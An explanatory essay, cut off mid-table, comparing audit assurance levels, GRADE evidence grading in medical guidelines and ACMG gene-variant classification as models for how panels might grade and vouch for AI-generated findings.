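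An example with invented numbers shows how much the level of assurance can matter. Suppose that one in ten emissions reports contains a material error, that reasonable assurance work finds 95% of these errors and limited assurance work finds 60%, and that neither raises false alarms. Of 1,000 reports, 100 contain an error. After reasonable assurance, 905 reports pass and 5 of them are wrong, or about 0.6%. After limited assurance, 940 pass and 40 of them are wrong, or about 4%, though many readers could accept either error rate.

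If half of all reports contained an error, which may be closer to the rate for AI findings in a new field, about 5% of the reports that passed under reasonable assurance would be wrong, and 29% under limited assurance. The limited assurance wording, "nothing has come to our attention", would then be rather poor support. The real standards give no error rates for either level, so readers cannot calculate these figures for an actual report, and nobody can test the calibration of either level.

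A practitioner can reach any of the four outcomes at either level of assurance. The IAASB's sample reports include one limited assurance engagement with a disclaimer and another with an adverse conclusion. A single report can also give reasonable assurance on some figures and limited assurance on others.

ISAE 3000 forbids practitioners from offering limited assurance when they cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance. A client may ask for the lower level because its readers' needs have changed, but missing evidence is not an acceptable reason. A subject that nobody can measure consistently is unsuitable for both levels. Limited assurance is for situations where more checking is possible but not worth the cost.

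A newer standard, ISSA 5000, applies the same two levels to sustainability reports, which cover matters such as emissions and working conditions. According to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025), it takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. ISAE 3000 will remain in use for other subjects, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). An accountant hired to give assurance on an AI finding would therefore probably work under ISAE 3000, unless the finding was part of a company's accounts or sustainability report.

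### Relying on an expert

Auditors often have to judge figures that they are not trained to produce. An oil company's accounts depend on how much oil is underground, and an insurer's depend on how long its customers will live. ISA 620 lets an auditor use a specialist from inside or outside the firm and treat the specialist's conclusions as evidence. The British edition, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 620 (Revised November 2019)*, still makes the auditor solely responsible for the opinion.

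Suppose an oil company reports reserves of 80 million barrels, and its auditor hires a petroleum engineer to assess the figure. The auditor has to evaluate:

- The engineer: whether this person has the right skills, enough time and no ties to the company that could bias the answer.
- The methods and assumptions: whether other petroleum engineers generally accept them, and whether they suit the accounting rules.
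- The data: whether the drilling and production records that the engineer used are relevant, complete and accurate.
- The conclusion: whether it is reasonable and fits the other evidence. If reserves were 90 million barrels last year and the company has since pumped 10 million, 80 million is plausible. An estimate of 120 million would need an explanation, such as a new discovery.

The auditor can do most of this without being able to repeat the geological work, but must learn enough about the field to set the task and judge the answer. If doubts remain, the auditor can ask for more work or consult a second engineer. If nothing resolves them, the auditor may have to modify the opinion for lack of evidence.

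Recent amendments make the first test stricter. IAASB (2026) now explicitly bars auditors from using an expert whom they find to lack the necessary competence, or whose objectivity they cannot secure. According to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), the older text only implied this ban, and several people who commented on the draft wanted it made explicit so that auditors would apply it consistently. Ethical codes may go further and forbid using an expert when the auditor cannot determine whether the expert is competent. The change applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

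ISA 620 defines an expert as an "individual or organization", which excludes an AI system, but its tests for experts are still useful to a panel that wants to use AI to check an AI finding. The panel can look at the system's record on similar problems, the data it used and whether its answer fits what is already known. It also needs to consider objectivity. For example, the IAASB says an auditor may be unable to use an expert who played a significant part in preparing the information under audit. By the same reasoning, the AI system that produced a finding is a poor choice to review it, and so is another copy of the same model.

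The auditor should keep all the responsibility because investors hire an auditor to make judgements they cannot make themselves. If the auditor could pass the blame to the petroleum engineer, investors would have to assess the engineer themselves. The argument is stronger for AI. A panel should never excuse a mistake by saying that the model checked the work, because the panel can lose its reputation over a bad endorsement, while an AI system has no licence or professional standing to lose.

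ISA 620's rule on mentioning experts would be a bad model for scientific bodies. An auditor who gives a clean opinion must not mention the expert unless the law requires it, presumably because a mention could suggest shared responsibility. A panel that used AI to check a finding should disclose this, as the cryptographers did in their note on resource estimates, because readers need to know it to judge the basis of the grade. The panel can accept full responsibility in the same sentence.

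### Applying the audit rule to AI findings

The two-by-two table carries over to AI findings fairly easily. Suppose an AI system draws a flood-risk map of a country's 50 districts, and the government asks its water agency to vouch for the map. If the agency's engineers find that the system used an outdated survey in two districts, they can endorse the map except for those two. If they cannot get river records for two districts, they can make the same exception but say that the map may contain errors there. If they find that the system read heights in feet as metres throughout, they should give an adverse opinion.

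The hardest case is a map that looks plausible but depends on a step nobody can check. For example, the AI system may have turned rainfall into water levels by a method that the engineers cannot follow or test, and an error in this step would affect every district. The audit rule then requires a disclaimer rather than a weaker endorsement such as "moderate confidence", even if the engineers have checked nine-tenths of the work, because so much depends on the unchecked part. Similarly, a single unchecked step in a long proof can leave the whole theorem in doubt.

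The bridge regulator's statement in the first section would also fail the rule. Nobody had examined the corrosion records, and errors in them could affect all 400 bridges, so an auditor would probably regard the gap as pervasive and disclaim. Checking only a sample of the bridges would not be a problem in itself, because auditors routinely test samples. The regulator could instead vouch only for the calculations. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners may accept an engagement on part of a subject, but should consider whether it would meet the readers' needs. An opinion on the calculations alone would not help a railway company much, because it mostly wants to know whether its bridges are safe.

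#### For importing the rule

People tend to leave out the reservations when they repeat a weak endorsement. The *Annals of Mathematics* did this when it dropped the caveat on the Kepler proof, and a company selling a product has a stronger motive to do the same. "The agency expresses no opinion" is much harder to turn into an advertisement than "the agency has moderate confidence".

The rule also gives the producer of a finding a reason to supply evidence. If an AI company could get a "moderate" grade while keeping its data secret, it might settle for that. Under the audit rule, it would get nothing useful until it let the panel see the data.

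Finally, a grade can suggest that a panel knows something it doesn't. If the engineers cannot assess the central step of the flood map, they have no clear basis for a figure of 70%. They might be reacting to how professional the map looks, and AI systems are good at producing professional-looking work whether or not it is correct.

#### Against importing it

The rule can discard useful information. An auditor in the position of the Kepler referees would have had to disclaim an opinion. The referees' statement that they were "99% certain" of the proof was more informative, and the proof turned out to be correct.

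Evidence about a finding can also come from outside it, such as from the AI system's track record. If 190 of a system's last 200 flood maps proved accurate, the next one has about a 95% chance of being accurate before anyone checks it, provided that it is a similar kind of map. A disclaimer would treat this map the same as one from a system with no record. Auditors need such figures less, because they can usually expect a company to keep proper records and produce them on request. For some AI findings, no one, including the company that built the system, may be able to supply the missing explanation.

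A third difficulty is that readers may have to act anyway. A town deciding where to build houses next year will use some map, and it would be better off with a rough probability than with none. Under the audit table, a small change in the judgement of what is pervasive can also move a finding from a nearly full endorsement to no endorsement.

On balance, panels should adopt the disclaimer but be free to add to it. The water agency could write that it was unable to check the rainfall method and therefore expresses no opinion on whether the map is right. In a separate sentence, it could report that 95% of the system's earlier maps proved accurate. This tells the town what is known without the agency vouching for something it has not checked. A real drawback is that some readers will remember only the 95%.

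The reason evidence is missing should matter more than it does in ISA 705. If an AI company is withholding evidence it could provide, the panel should give a bare disclaimer, because adding a helpful number would reward the company for withholding it. If nobody can obtain the evidence, a bare disclaimer puts pressure on no one, so the case for adding a track record is much stronger.

### How the grades work in use

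The middle grade can fall out of use when an authority accepts only the top one. The staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, generally do not accept a listed company's annual accounts with a qualified opinion, whether the problem is an accounting error or missing evidence. Companies have to correct the error or find the evidence before they file. This is good for investors as long as the auditor resists pressure to overlook problems. That pressure can be strong, because a qualified opinion, which is a moderate outcome under ISA 705, can have the same consequence for the company as an adverse one. If a government accepted AI findings only with the highest grade, panels would soon face similar pressure and would probably stop using the grades in between.

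Disclaimers can also become routine. The US Department of Defense had its first full audit for the 2018 financial year, and its auditors disclaimed an opinion on the accounts every year from then through 2025. Congress has kept funding the department but has set a deadline of the end of 2028 for a clean opinion. The disclaimers are correct under the rules, but readers learned little from the eighth that they had not learned from the first. Separate audits of the department's parts are more informative. The Marine Corps received a clean opinion for 2023, the first for any US military service.

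More than 900 audits of English local authorities were overdue in September 2023. The government set a "backstop" of 13 December 2024, by which authorities had to publish audited accounts for all years up to 2022–23. Auditors who could not finish in time had to disclaim, and they did so for hundreds of sets of accounts. The disclaimers cleared the backlog on paper but gave almost no information about how well any particular council kept its books, because the main reason for the missing evidence was lack of time.

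The disclaimers also affected other accounts. A council's auditor normally starts from last year's audited figures, so a disclaimer for one year makes the next audit harder. Auditors expect to need several years to rebuild assurance. The UK's national auditor disclaimed the accounts of the whole public sector for 2022–23, largely because only about one in ten English local authorities had supplied audited figures. Something similar could happen with AI findings if researchers build new results on earlier ones that a panel had no time to check. A panel should at least separate "we ran out of time" from "we could not check this", since more time would help only in the first case.

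Readers do not always notice the level of assurance either. In an experiment reported in *Assurance of Sustainability Reports* (Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart, 2009), assurance made a sustainability report seem more reliable, but the level of assurance had no significant effect by itself. Readers did place more confidence in reasonable assurance when it came from a leading accounting firm than from a specialist consultant. One experiment is not conclusive, but it gives a panel reason to worry that "nothing has come to our attention" will sound like approval to many people. If the panel can estimate what share of errors the checking would probably have caught, stating that share should be clearer than relying on the difference between two standard phrases.

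### Assurance levels for AI developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a similar scale for audits of the companies that build AI. Its four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of particular systems over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. It recommends AAL-1 as the baseline for advanced AI in general. That is a modest start, since The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AAL-1 as roughly today's practice, in which outsiders do limited testing with restricted access to the models. These audits would cover a developer's claims about safety and security, so they would not show whether a particular proof or forecast from its models is correct. Like reasonable and limited assurance, the levels describe how thoroughly the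 auditors looked, and a company could do badly at any of them. Anyone who reports that a developer "passed its audit" would therefore need to give the level.

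## How medical guideline panels grade evidence

Doctors have to treat patients even when the evidence is poor, so the panels that write medical guidelines often give advice where an auditor would disclaim an opinion. To avoid overstating what they know, many panels publish two grades. One describes how well the evidence supports a claim about a treatment, and the other how firmly the panel recommends the treatment.

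Medical guideline panels usually use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, the group began in 2000, and more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries now endorse or use its system. In 2025 Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada and colleagues published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven papers in the medical journal *The BMJ*.

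Panels grade the "certainty of evidence", which the GRADE Working Group defines as the certainty that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a range. A panel therefore has to rate the evidence on a specific question, such as whether aspirin prevents any heart attacks, or whether it prevents enough to matter to patients.

### The four levels of certainty

A panel rates the evidence separately for each important outcome, including harms. Evidence starts at "high" if it comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, and at "low" if it comes from observational studies, in which patients and doctors decide. Observational evidence starts lower because people who chose a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that statistical adjustment cannot account for.

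The panel then looks for five problems, each of which can lower the certainty by one level or sometimes two:

- Risk of bias: faults in a study's design or conduct may have pushed its results in one direction. For example, patients knew which treatment they were getting, or many of them dropped out.
- Inconsistency: the studies disagree and nobody can explain why.
- Indirectness: the studies covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from the ones the panel is asking about.
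- Imprecision: the range of plausible effects is so wide that it crosses the threshold.
- Publication bias: studies with disappointing results probably never appeared in print.

Publication bias can be large. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and 22 of those were never published, while 11 were published as if they had been positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have seen 48 apparently positive trials and three others.

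Panels can also raise certainty, mainly for observational studies with no serious faults. If a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, the panel can consider raising certainty by one level, or by two if the risk changes more than fivefold. Hidden differences between patients could easily produce a small effect, but probably not one this large. For example, a review of observational studies found that the odds of sudden infant death were about 4.5 times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for those who slept on their backs. That effect is large enough to raise the evidence from low to moderate certainty.

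A second reason for raising certainty is that larger doses have larger effects. Guyatt and colleagues warn that this pattern can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smoking caused the cancer, and heavy smokers also drank more coffee. A third reason, included in the full GRADE system but not in Core GRADE, is that any remaining bias would probably have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

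The starting levels are sensible defaults, but the system allows at least one clear exception. GRADE would treat a study of more than 97,000 people who had colonoscopies as high-certainty evidence of harm, even though it had no comparison group. The study found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000, and people who haven't had a colonoscopy almost never suffer one in any given month. Trials normally help rule out other explanations, but here there are hardly any.

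Each level has standard wording. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, recommend statements like these:

| Certainty | What the panel writes |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces deaths |
| Moderate | The treatment likely reduces deaths |
| Low | The treatment may reduce deaths |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the treatment reduces deaths |

The words used in GRADE tables have no official probabilities. "Likely" in a GRADE table means only that the evidence is of moderate certainty, while in an IPCC report it means a probability of at least 66%.

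### Corticosteroids for pneumonia

The Core GRADE papers use the example of whether to give corticosteroids, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, to adults who catch pneumonia outside hospital and are then admitted. A review of randomised trials found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients among those who took them. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, was 6 to 52 fewer deaths per 1,000.

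The evidence starts at high certainty because it comes from randomised trials. If the panel finds no other problems, the final rating depends on imprecision, which the panel judges against a threshold. If the panel asks only whether corticosteroids prevent any deaths, the certainty stays high because the whole interval shows a benefit. If it asks whether the benefit is big enough to matter, and sets the smallest difference that matters at 10 deaths per 1,000, the certainty falls to moderate because the interval includes some smaller effects. If it sets that difference at 5 deaths per 1,000, the certainty stays high.

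The analysis of hospital stays in a review of corticosteroids shows how GRADE handles studies of mixed quality. Three trials with a low risk of bias (1,288 patients) found that corticosteroids shortened the stay by 1.0 day, while six trials with a high risk of bias (359 patients) found a reduction of 4.4 days.

Under a rule from Guyatt and colleagues, a panel uses all the studies and lowers the certainty if doubtful studies carry more than about 55 to 65% of the statistical weight. If the better studies carry a substantial share, the panel compares the two groups. When they broadly agree, it uses all the studies, because the suspected faults seem to have had little effect. When they disagree, it uses only the better studies. It does not lower the certainty for risk of bias in either case. Here the three better trials carried 69% of the weight and their results differed greatly from those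 of the other six, so the reviewers dropped the six.

This is how the results would look in a simplified version of GRADE's "summary of findings" table, assuming that the panel finds no further problems:

| Question | Best estimate (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Do corticosteroids prevent any deaths? | 29 fewer per 1,000 (52 to 6 fewer) | High |
| Do they prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000? | Same | Moderate |
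| Do they prevent at least 5 deaths per 1,000? | Same | High |
| Do they shorten the hospital stay at all? | 1.0 day shorter (1.8 to 0.2 days) | High |

The first three rows come from the same trials, so a reader who sees "moderate certainty" without the question it applies to could think the trials were flawed. The bridge regulator in the first section faced the same issue when it vouched for any given bridge but not for all 400.

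Wider intervals can lower the certainty rating by two levels. Guyatt and colleagues also describe a review of lower doses of corticosteroids for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The best estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Because this range includes both an important benefit and an important harm, the certainty falls from high to low. They suggest that panels also check the rating against the wording used to report it. These results don't justify telling patients that the lower dose "likely" saves lives, but "may" seems fair.

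Many of these steps need judgement. Review teams disagree, for instance, about how many faults make a whole study untrustworthy. Guyatt and colleagues describe one team that required a single fault, another that required two, and a third that required three. They find a threshold above two hard to defend, but admit that nobody knows, and probably nobody ever will know, how often a risk of bias leads to actual bias.

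### Strong and conditional recommendations

The second grade has only two levels, strong and conditional. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains them by what patients would choose. A strong recommendation implies that all or nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment. A conditional one, which some panels call "weak", implies that most would but a sizeable minority would not. A doctor can follow a strong recommendation more or less automatically but needs to discuss a conditional one with the patient.

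Under *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel making recommendations for individual patients should mainly consider the certainty of the evidence, what patients value, and the balance of benefits, harms and burdens. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness matter more when the panel advises a whole health service.

Because of these factors, a panel can have high certainty in the evidence and still make only a conditional recommendation. For example, a panel might be highly certain that a drug prevents 10 strokes per 1,000 patients over five years and causes 8 serious bleeds. Many people fear a stroke more than a bleed and would take the drug, but someone who has already had a bleeding ulcer might reasonably refuse. The panel should therefore make a conditional recommendation, even though more trials would add almost nothing to its certainty. If the drug costs £2,000 a year, treating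 1,000 patients for five years costs £10 million, or £1 million for each stroke prevented. A panel that advises a health service might then recommend against it on the same evidence.

A panel can also make a strong recommendation based on poor evidence. *Strong Public Health Recommendations from Weak Evidence?* describes European guidance on meningococcal disease that made four strong recommendations and five weak ones. One of the strong recommendations was based on very low-quality evidence, while some of the weak ones had moderate-quality evidence.

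GRADE discourages strong recommendations on low or very low certainty, because a panel that is unsure about the benefits and harms can rarely be sure which is greater. It does recognise five situations that may justify one. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline-writing software, gives a real example of each:

| Situation | Example |
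|---|---|
| The condition is life-threatening and the treatment might save lives | For the antiviral drug oseltamivir in bird flu |
| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Against azathioprine with corticosteroids for a scarring disease of the lungs |
| Two options seem about equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For antibiotics before radiotherapy in an early stomach lymphoma |
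| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful | Against certain newer blood thinners for women planning a pregnancy |
| The treatment might do catastrophic harm | Against testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In all five situations, the panel would feel little regret if later evidence proved it wrong. In four of them, the strong recommendation favours the safer or cheaper option. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment whose benefit is in doubt only in the life-threatening case. Panels could usefully apply the same reasoning to AI findings. If an AI analysis suggested that one of two equally good epilepsy drugs might cause birth defects, a panel could strongly recommend the other one to women planning a pregnancy, long before it knew whether the analysis was right. An AI analysis suggesting that a new epilepsy drug works better than the old ones wouldn't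 justify recommending the new drug as strongly.

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted GRADE in 2007 but has often departed from its advice against basing strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined WHO guidelines that graded both the strength of their recommendations and the certainty of the evidence. According to the HIV information service i-Base, there were 43 such guidelines with 456 recommendations, of which 289 were strong. Of the strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on low-certainty evidence (95) or very low-certainty evidence (65).

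The WHO often deals with deadly diseases and cheap treatments, where the five situations are common, so a high count alone is not a fault. But a follow-up by the same research group, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence (study quality)*, concluded that such recommendations were often inconsistent with GRADE's guidance. The original paper mentions one likely reason, that experts on panels are sometimes reluctant to make weak recommendations. They may fear that governments will ignore weak ones. If so, the second grade partly measures how much the panel wants people to act, and readers can no longer infer from "strong" that nearly every informed patient would agree.

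Panels that assess AI findings will feel the same temptation. Publishing the two grades side by side makes it easier to resist, because anyone can see when a strong recommendation rests on weak evidence and ask which of the five situations applies. The WHO researchers could count the mismatches only because the guidelines printed both grades.

### Do the grades predict anything?

If the grades mean what readers think, two careful people should usually give the same evidence the same grade, and highly graded estimates should change less when new studies arrive. Gartlehner, Dobrescu, Evans and their colleagues tested both expectations in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Strength of Evidence Grades* (2015). They took 50 sets of trials that reviewers for Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews, had graded as high certainty. They then assembled 160 smaller sets using only the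 earliest few trials from each, so they already knew what the later trials had found.

Thirteen professional reviewers graded these sets using the version of GRADE that American government-funded review centres follow. Two reviewers graded each set independently, without knowing the eventual result. Their agreement was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate. Six of the 13 had used GRADE in five reviews or fewer, so a more experienced group might agree more often.

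The researchers then checked whether each early estimate had stayed stable, meaning that its statistical significance had not changed and its size was close to that of the final one. An earlier survey of people who write and use reviews had found what they expected of each grade:

- High: they expected at least 86% of estimates to stay stable. Between 71 and 76% did, depending on how strictly the researchers defined "stable".
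- Moderate: the results matched expectations.
- Very low: they expected no more than 33% to stay stable. On the strictest definition, 54% did.

The researchers also calculated how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable estimate, the stable one had the better grade only 56 to 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% expected by chance. Gartlehner and colleagues concluded that the system could not reliably predict which estimates would last, and that many low grades were too strict.

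That is a poor result, but the study has weaknesses. The reviewers gave only 17 sets the top grade, so 71% means that 12 estimates were stable when about 15 were expected, a gap that chance could explain. The choice of questions is a more serious problem. All 50 eventually had high-certainty evidence, so the sample left out questions where early, uncertain findings were never confirmed. This selection may well have made low grades look too strict.

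*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (2024) avoids that problem by comparing 150 ordinary Cochrane reviews with their updated versions. Of the 29 that began with high certainty and no recorded problems, 27 kept the same direction of effect and the same statistical significance. The lower grades differed little from one another, with 76% of moderate-certainty reviews, 65% of low and 75% of very low staying the same.

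The figure for "very low" evidence is less surprising given how the study counts change. An estimate based on a few small trials is often too imprecise to show anything, and it will probably still be too imprecise after one more small trial, which counts as no change. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that "moderate" evidence is more stable than "low" evidence.

The number of recorded problems predicted changes in the estimates rather better than the grade did. Estimates stayed the same in 93% of reviews with no recorded problem, 75% with one, 68% with two and 62% with three. A body that grades AI findings therefore has reason to list the problems next to the grade, because readers may learn more from the list than from the grade.

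Other results are mixed. *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues) also compared 150 pairs of Cochrane reviews. It counted an estimate as probably true if it changed by less than 10%, and found that the chance of this fell by about 20% with each step down in certainty. With a stricter limit of 5%, the steady decline was less clear, but the chance was still higher for high-certainty evidence (53%) than for the rest (25%). *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low-quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues) found no systematic difference in the size of effects between high- and low-certainty evidence. Low certainty therefore means that a treatment's benefit is harder to know, not that it is probably exaggerated.

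All these studies use stability as a proxy for truth because nobody knows the true answers. But if every trial of a drug has the same fault, new trials will keep producing the same wrong number. The studies also test something slightly different from what Core GRADE rates. A panel that is highly certain that corticosteroids prevent some deaths would still be right if the best estimate later fell from 29 per 1,000 to 15, but these studies might count that as a failure.

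Mercuri and Gafni make the more basic criticism that the GRADE Working Group has never justified its rules, either by showing in theory why they should lead to valid recommendations or by showing in practice that they do. The studies of stability answer this only in part, because they support the top grade well but the distinctions below it rather weakly. The grades would have been easier to test if the working group had attached probabilities to them. Because it hadn't, Gartlehner's team had to use a survey to find out what people took the grades to mean.

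### Evidence from models

Some questions have no suitable trials. Nobody has followed women for 40 years to compare every possible schedule of breast cancer screening, so researchers simulate the schedules on a computer. *Developing WHO guidelines* argues for formally including such modelling in WHO guidelines and using GRADE to assess it.

Because a model's results depend on its inputs, *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*, a review for the European Commission, first gave the results the same certainty rating as the least certain of the model's main inputs. If a model used high-certainty figures for how common the cancer is, moderate-certainty figures for how often a scan finds it, and low-certainty figures for how much early treatment helps, its prediction of lives saved would start at low certainty. The reviewers then assessed whether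 the model itself was credible (counted under risk of bias) and whether it was relevant to their question (counted under indirectness).

Another approach rates the model's credibility separately. *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe* rated each model as poor, fair or good on its quality of reporting, its inputs, its credibility, its outputs and how directly it addressed the question. The reviewers then combined these five ratings into one of the four usual levels.

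Starting from the weakest input is a sound rule for AI predictions too, but it isn't enough. In an ordinary simulation, experts can read the equations, and most of the doubt concerns the inputs. With a large AI model, most of the doubt may concern the model itself. The inputs could be excellent hospital records, while nobody can explain how the model got from them to its prediction. A panel that looked only at the inputs would start its rating at high and might never consider the main problem.

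### Language models as raters

AI systems can also help with the grading. Several studies have compared language models with human reviewers at assessing risk of bias, which is only one of the five reasons for lowering certainty but accounts for much of the grading work.

In *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment*, the model's judgements of randomised trials showed only slight to fair agreement with those in published Cochrane reviews, and the researchers advised against using the model on its own. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* reports better results, with the models' overall judgements matching Cochrane's for 57.5% of trials when assessing the effect of being assigned a treatment and 70% when assessing the effect of sticking to it. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* found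 overall agreement well above that of some pairs of human reviewers, but clearly below the 80% or so that the best pairs reach.

Claude 2 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so these figures are little evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do. Agreement with human reviewers is also a weak standard, because a model can't consistently match reviewers who disagree with each other. Guyatt and colleagues report that Cochrane's current tool for judging trials has a record of low agreement between reviewers.

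A better test would copy Gartlehner's design. Researchers could give a model the early trials on a question, have it assign a GRADE rating, and see whether its ratings predict later changes better than the human ones, which did only slightly better than chance. They would have to use trials from after the model's training, or its ratings might reflect later results in its training data. If the model did better, a panel would have a good reason to use its ratings even where they differed from the panel's own.

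### Reasoning that the panel cannot inspect

Reasoning that nobody can follow is less of a problem in medicine than in most fields, because a trial tests whether a treatment works, not why. If an AI system proposed a new drug for reasons nobody could follow, and three large trials then showed that the drug saved lives, a GRADE panel would rate the evidence from the trials without considering the system's reasoning.

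An AI analysis can itself be the evidence that a panel grades. Suppose an AI system studies the records of 80,000 heart patients and reports that those on a certain drug had 0.45 times the usual risk of returning to hospital, with an interval from 0.42 to 0.48. Sicker patients may have been less likely to get the drug, so the system adjusted for differences between patients, but the panel can't see how. The evidence is observational, so its rating starts at low. Since the drug appears to more than halve the risk, the panel could consider raising the rating to moderate, but whether it should depends almost entirely on the adjustment.

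Checking for most of GRADE's five problems would not reveal a mistake in the system's method. The interval is narrow, so the evidence isn't imprecise, but the interval accounts only for chance. The patients and the drug are the right ones, so the evidence isn't indirect. If the company runs the system ten times and gets the same answer, the results are consistent, but they would be just as consistent if the system made the same mistake every time.

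Publication bias looks more promising, because it is the one part of GRADE that deals with evidence a panel cannot see. The system may have analysed hundreds of drugs, and the company may have reported only the most striking result, so a panel should ask how many it tried. But GRADE treats publication bias leniently. Panels normally call it "undetected" and deduct nothing unless there are warning signs, such as a set of small trials all paid for by industry. This is reasonable when a panel only suspects that something is missing. With the AI analysis, the panel knows it hasn't seen the adjustment, so the auditor's stricter approach to missing evidence is more suitable.

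The remaining option, risk of bias, is the closest fit. GRADE already treats poor adjustment for differences between patients as a source of bias in observational studies. It also counts it as bias when researchers try many analyses of the same data and report the one they like. A panel that can't see the adjustment can't justify calling the risk low. Core GRADE sorts studies into only "low" and "high", so the panel would have to choose "high". The evidence rating then falls to very low, and the panel can't raise it for the large effect.

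This rating seems right if the panel can do nothing more, but the panel would also give "very low" to a study whose adjustment it had examined and found badly wrong. ISA 705 separates these cases with its disclaimer and its adverse opinion, while GRADE puts both in the bottom level. Readers can tell them apart only if the panel explains its reasons.

Reviewers using a newer tool for judging trials, which Guyatt and colleagues recommend, check whether researchers used a safeguard and, if not, whether its absence made any difference. For instance, newborn babies don't know which treatment they are getting, so it hardly matters if nobody tried to hide it from them. Similarly, a panel that can't inspect the AI system's adjustment can often check whether this matters by asking a statistician to analyse the same records by an ordinary method. If the result was 0.47, the finding would no longer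 depend on the hidden step, and the panel could rate the statistician's analysis on its merits. If the result was 0.85, the panel should use that figure and set the AI analysis aside, much as the pneumonia reviewers set aside the six doubtful trials.

Where no such check is possible, a panel would be clearer if it rated the AI system's credibility separately, as the review of physical activity campaigns did for economic models. The GRADE Working Group discourages modified versions of its system, with some reason, since it set out to replace a confusing variety of scales. A panel can respect that by keeping the standard rating and adding a sentence on what it could not inspect and how much of the result depends on it. It can also recommend a randomised trial of the drug, which would settle the question without anyone needing to understand how the AI system reached its answer.

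## How clinical geneticists weigh AI predictions about gene variants

Clinical geneticists routinely use AI predictions that nobody can verify individually, and they have fixed in advance how much weight each prediction may carry. They can set these weights because they can test the prediction tools on thousands of earlier cases with known answers.

The predictions concern variants, which are differences between a person's DNA and a reference sequence. Suppose a laboratory tests a man with a heart disease that can be inherited, and finds a previously unreported variant. It is a missense variant, which replaces one amino acid (a building block of a protein) with another. If the change damages the protein, it may explain his illness, and doctors can test his relatives for it. Relatives who don't carry the variant can stop having regular heart scans. If the laboratory wrongly identifies a harmless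 variant as the cause, some of those relatives will stop having scans while still at risk.

### Five classes and four strengths of evidence

Most laboratories follow a standard from two American professional bodies, the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology. In *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants*, Richards, Aziz and colleagues (2015) sort variants into five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic (disease-causing). "Likely" means more than 90% certain, a figure they admit is arbitrary. A guideline from the International Agency for Research on Cancer used 95%, but the working group thought doctors and patients would accept slightly more error.

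The class describes the variant, not the patient. A patient can carry a pathogenic variant and be ill for another reason, so the laboratory shouldn't change the class from one patient to the next.

Evidence of harm comes in four strengths. These are examples of each:

- Very strong: the variant stops the gene from producing its protein, and loss of that protein is a known cause of the disease.
- Strong: the patient has the disease and the variant, but neither parent has either, and tests confirm that they are the biological parents.
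- Moderate: the variant does not appear in large databases of the general population.
- Supporting: several relatives with the disease also carry the variant.

The standard then lists the combinations of evidence that lead to each class. For instance, one strong and one moderate item make a variant likely pathogenic. A similar list covers evidence that a variant is harmless. A variant that fits no combination, or has contradictory evidence, is classed as uncertain.

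Under the 2015 rules, a laboratory could count predictions from computer programs only once, and only as supporting evidence. Richards and colleagues had good reasons for these limits. Most programs for missense variants were 65–80% accurate on variants known to cause disease, and they tended to classify too many variants as harmful. Many also used the same data, so five programs that agreed did not provide five independent pieces of evidence.

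The working group considered assigning points to each kind of evidence. Most of the people it consulted liked the idea, but the group decided that points would imply a more exact understanding than anyone had. The verbal rules still turned out to contain implicit numbers.

### The numbers behind the rules

*Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework* (Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the 2015 rules were consistent with Bayes' theorem. It gave each strength of evidence an "odds of pathogenicity", which works as a likelihood ratio by multiplying the odds that the variant is harmful. The rules often let two items of one strength replace one item of the next strength up. Since ratios multiply, each ratio must then be the square of the one below it. If very strong evidence has a ratio of 350, strong evidence has 18.7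 (the square root of 350), moderate has 4.33 and supporting has 2.08.

They started from a 10% probability that a variant is harmful, or odds of 1 to 9. The last column below shows the points that geneticists later assigned to each strength.

| Strength | Ratio | Probability of harm with this item alone | Points |
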